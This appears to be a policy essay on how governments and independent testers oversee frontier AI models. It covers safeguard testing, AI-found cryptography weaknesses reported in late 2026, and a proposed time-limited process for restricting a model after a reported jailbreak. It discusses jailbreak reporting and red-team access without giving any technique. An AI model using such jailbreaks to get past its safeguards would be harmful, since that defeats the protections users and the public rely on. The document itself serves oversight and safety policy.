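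Testers in an AI testing channel would also have difficulty matching what they test to what customers use. They can confirm that two copies of a model's weights are identical by comparing a short digital fingerprint of each. Safeguards are harder to match because a developer may update its classifiers every few days. An agreement should therefore require the developer to log each change and let testers repeat a sample of their attacks on the live product.

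### The cryptography findings of late 2026

Developers and governments shared evidence more easily in November and December 2026, when AI models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments secret. Many people at first confused two separate sets of findings.

| | Published lattice results | Withheld findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic, with an internal Claude model | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, while testing unreleased models |
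| What they affect | Systems meant to resist future quantum computers | Some cryptography in use today |
| Who was told privately | The US government and a panel of cryptographers | The US government, which told Britain |
| What the public can check | The papers and machine-checked proofs | Only statements by the companies and governments |

Lattice cryptography protects secrets with mathematical problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 16 November, Anthropic gave its results on lattice cryptography to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of independent experts. CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) two weeks later, on the day Anthropic released its four papers. One paper describes a new attack for quantum computers. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers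 say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the other three support the security of lattice systems.

Anthropic wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone can run the check without trusting Anthropic or its model, and the result doesn't depend on how many attempts the model needed. A proof about an algorithm also covers every case the theorem describes, whereas a capability test covers only the tasks, budget and attempts the testers chose. A model that fails a capability test might pass it with a bigger budget.

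Without machine-checked proofs, experts have to find mistakes by reading. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen announced a nine-step quantum attack on lattice problems. Schneier (2024) explains in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* that nobody could have tested the attack on existing machines, but that its mistake was purely mathematical. Two researchers independently found the mistake in the ninth step within about a week. The proof assistant Lean should catch this kind of error before publication.

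Lean cannot confirm that the theorem it has checked is the one people care about. *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a post on the blog Number 10, points out that a formally correct proof may not match every claim in the published paper. It also doesn't show that an attack is practical. For a fixed number of components, the steps needed for Anthropic's attack grow roughly as:

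n^(c log n)

Here n is the size of each component and c is a constant. The current US standards use n = 256, and the base-2 logarithm of 256 is 8. If c were 1, the attack would take 256^8 steps, or 2^64, which a large organisation could manage on ordinary computers. If c were 20, it would take 2^1280 steps, which no computer could ever finish. The growth rate is the same in both cases. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the standards.

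Experts therefore still had to judge whether the proof mattered in practice, and three bodies reached similar conclusions. CIRG found that the attack fell far short of breaking the US standards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to keep to their existing timetables for adopting post-quantum systems, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. The independent panel's agreement is valuable because NIST published those standards and so had a reason to defend them. The panel was also more cautious, as it expected the attack to improve and recommended standardising alternatives based on different mathematics.

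CIRG also asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. The same information about Amazon's technique could have helped officials in June.

The withheld findings are much harder to judge from outside. On 2 December, US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not tell at the time whether the agencies meant the lattice results. The next day the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that it was a different discovery, both "new" and "valid". Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that Britain had learned of it from the US through classified channels.

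The companies identified themselves on 5 December in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which Anthropic (2026) published. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret, so outsiders can't check how promptly they reported. Secrecy seems justified here, because a published method might let attackers read private messages before anyone could replace the affected systems. But the first official statement could have ruled out the lattice results without helping an attacker, which would have prevented days of confusion.

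These cases were also easier than June's because everyone wanted the same remedy, a faster move to newer cryptography, and nobody was demanding that a company withdraw a product. If officials had argued that the models were too dangerous to release because they could find such weaknesses, the proofs would not have settled the matter. A proof shows that an attack exists, but not how easily a customer could get the model to find another one.

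### Objections and replies

Testers who rely on a developer for access and computing power may be reluctant to criticise it. Governments could fairly easily provide the computing power instead. At the median price, AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range would cost about $2,000, which a government can afford. Large searches for jailbreaks cost much more, but public money could fund a basic programme and companies' contributions could extend it. Only the developer, however, can provide access to an unreleased model. An agreement should therefore guarantee access until a test is complete and deny the developer a veto over the results, including the kind Anthropic had over METR's review.

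Developers also depend on the government. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while the government could switch off its models. A company in that position might accept a weak finding to avoid a fight. Written reasons and a neutral panel would protect it a little, since it could point out an error without openly defying the government.

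Companies may use a reporting channel to hurt their rivals. Amazon develops models of its own, and the other companies that called officials in June may have been competitors too. Refusing such reports would be a mistake, because rivals have the skill and the motive to look hard for flaws. Google's Project Zero security team has for years reported flaws in Apple's and Microsoft's products, normally giving the company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. People trust these reports because others can reproduce them. A company that reports a jailbreak should likewise have to supply the prompts, declare its interest, and say whether the technique works on its own models.

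Sharing a secret more widely also makes a leak more likely. If each person who knows it has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 people and 63% with 100. Rumours about the lattice results spread for two weeks before publication, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA, a widely used encryption system. The best protection is to give each secret to as few people as possible and not to collect secrets in one place without good reason. For example, testers could examine usage records at the developer's offices and delete their copies of a jailbreak once the developer has fixed it. The people who know about a jailbreak have to include the developer, which can't fix it otherwise.

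The most serious objection is that a careful process could be too slow. If criminals were using a jailbreak to attack hospitals, officials could not wait a week for a panel. They could act immediately, however, if the restriction lapsed unless somebody confirmed it. American federal courts already work this way. A judge can issue an emergency order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. A version for AI models might be:

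1. Officials restrict the model at once. Within 24 hours they give the developer the technique and their reasons in writing.
2. CAISI and the developer each try to reproduce the finding, and test how far the technique goes and whether other models can do the same.
3. By the seventh day, a senior official who did not issue the order confirms it in writing, or it lapses.
4. A confirmed restriction lapses after another 30 days unless officials renew it on updated evidence.

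The order's time limit would have to pause if the developer refused to cooperate, because otherwise the developer could wait for the order to expire. Officials should also be able to confirm a restriction when the tests are inconclusive, provided they explain what harm they fear and which further test would settle the question. A careless official could still confirm every order, so the confirmations should be public where possible.

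Under these rules, the June order would have lapsed on 19 June unless officials confirmed it. They might well have confirmed it, since Anthropic's new classifier may not have been ready. But Anthropic would have had the government's reasons by the evening of 13 June, and the official deciding whether to continue the order would have had CAISI's results and Anthropic's comparison with other models.
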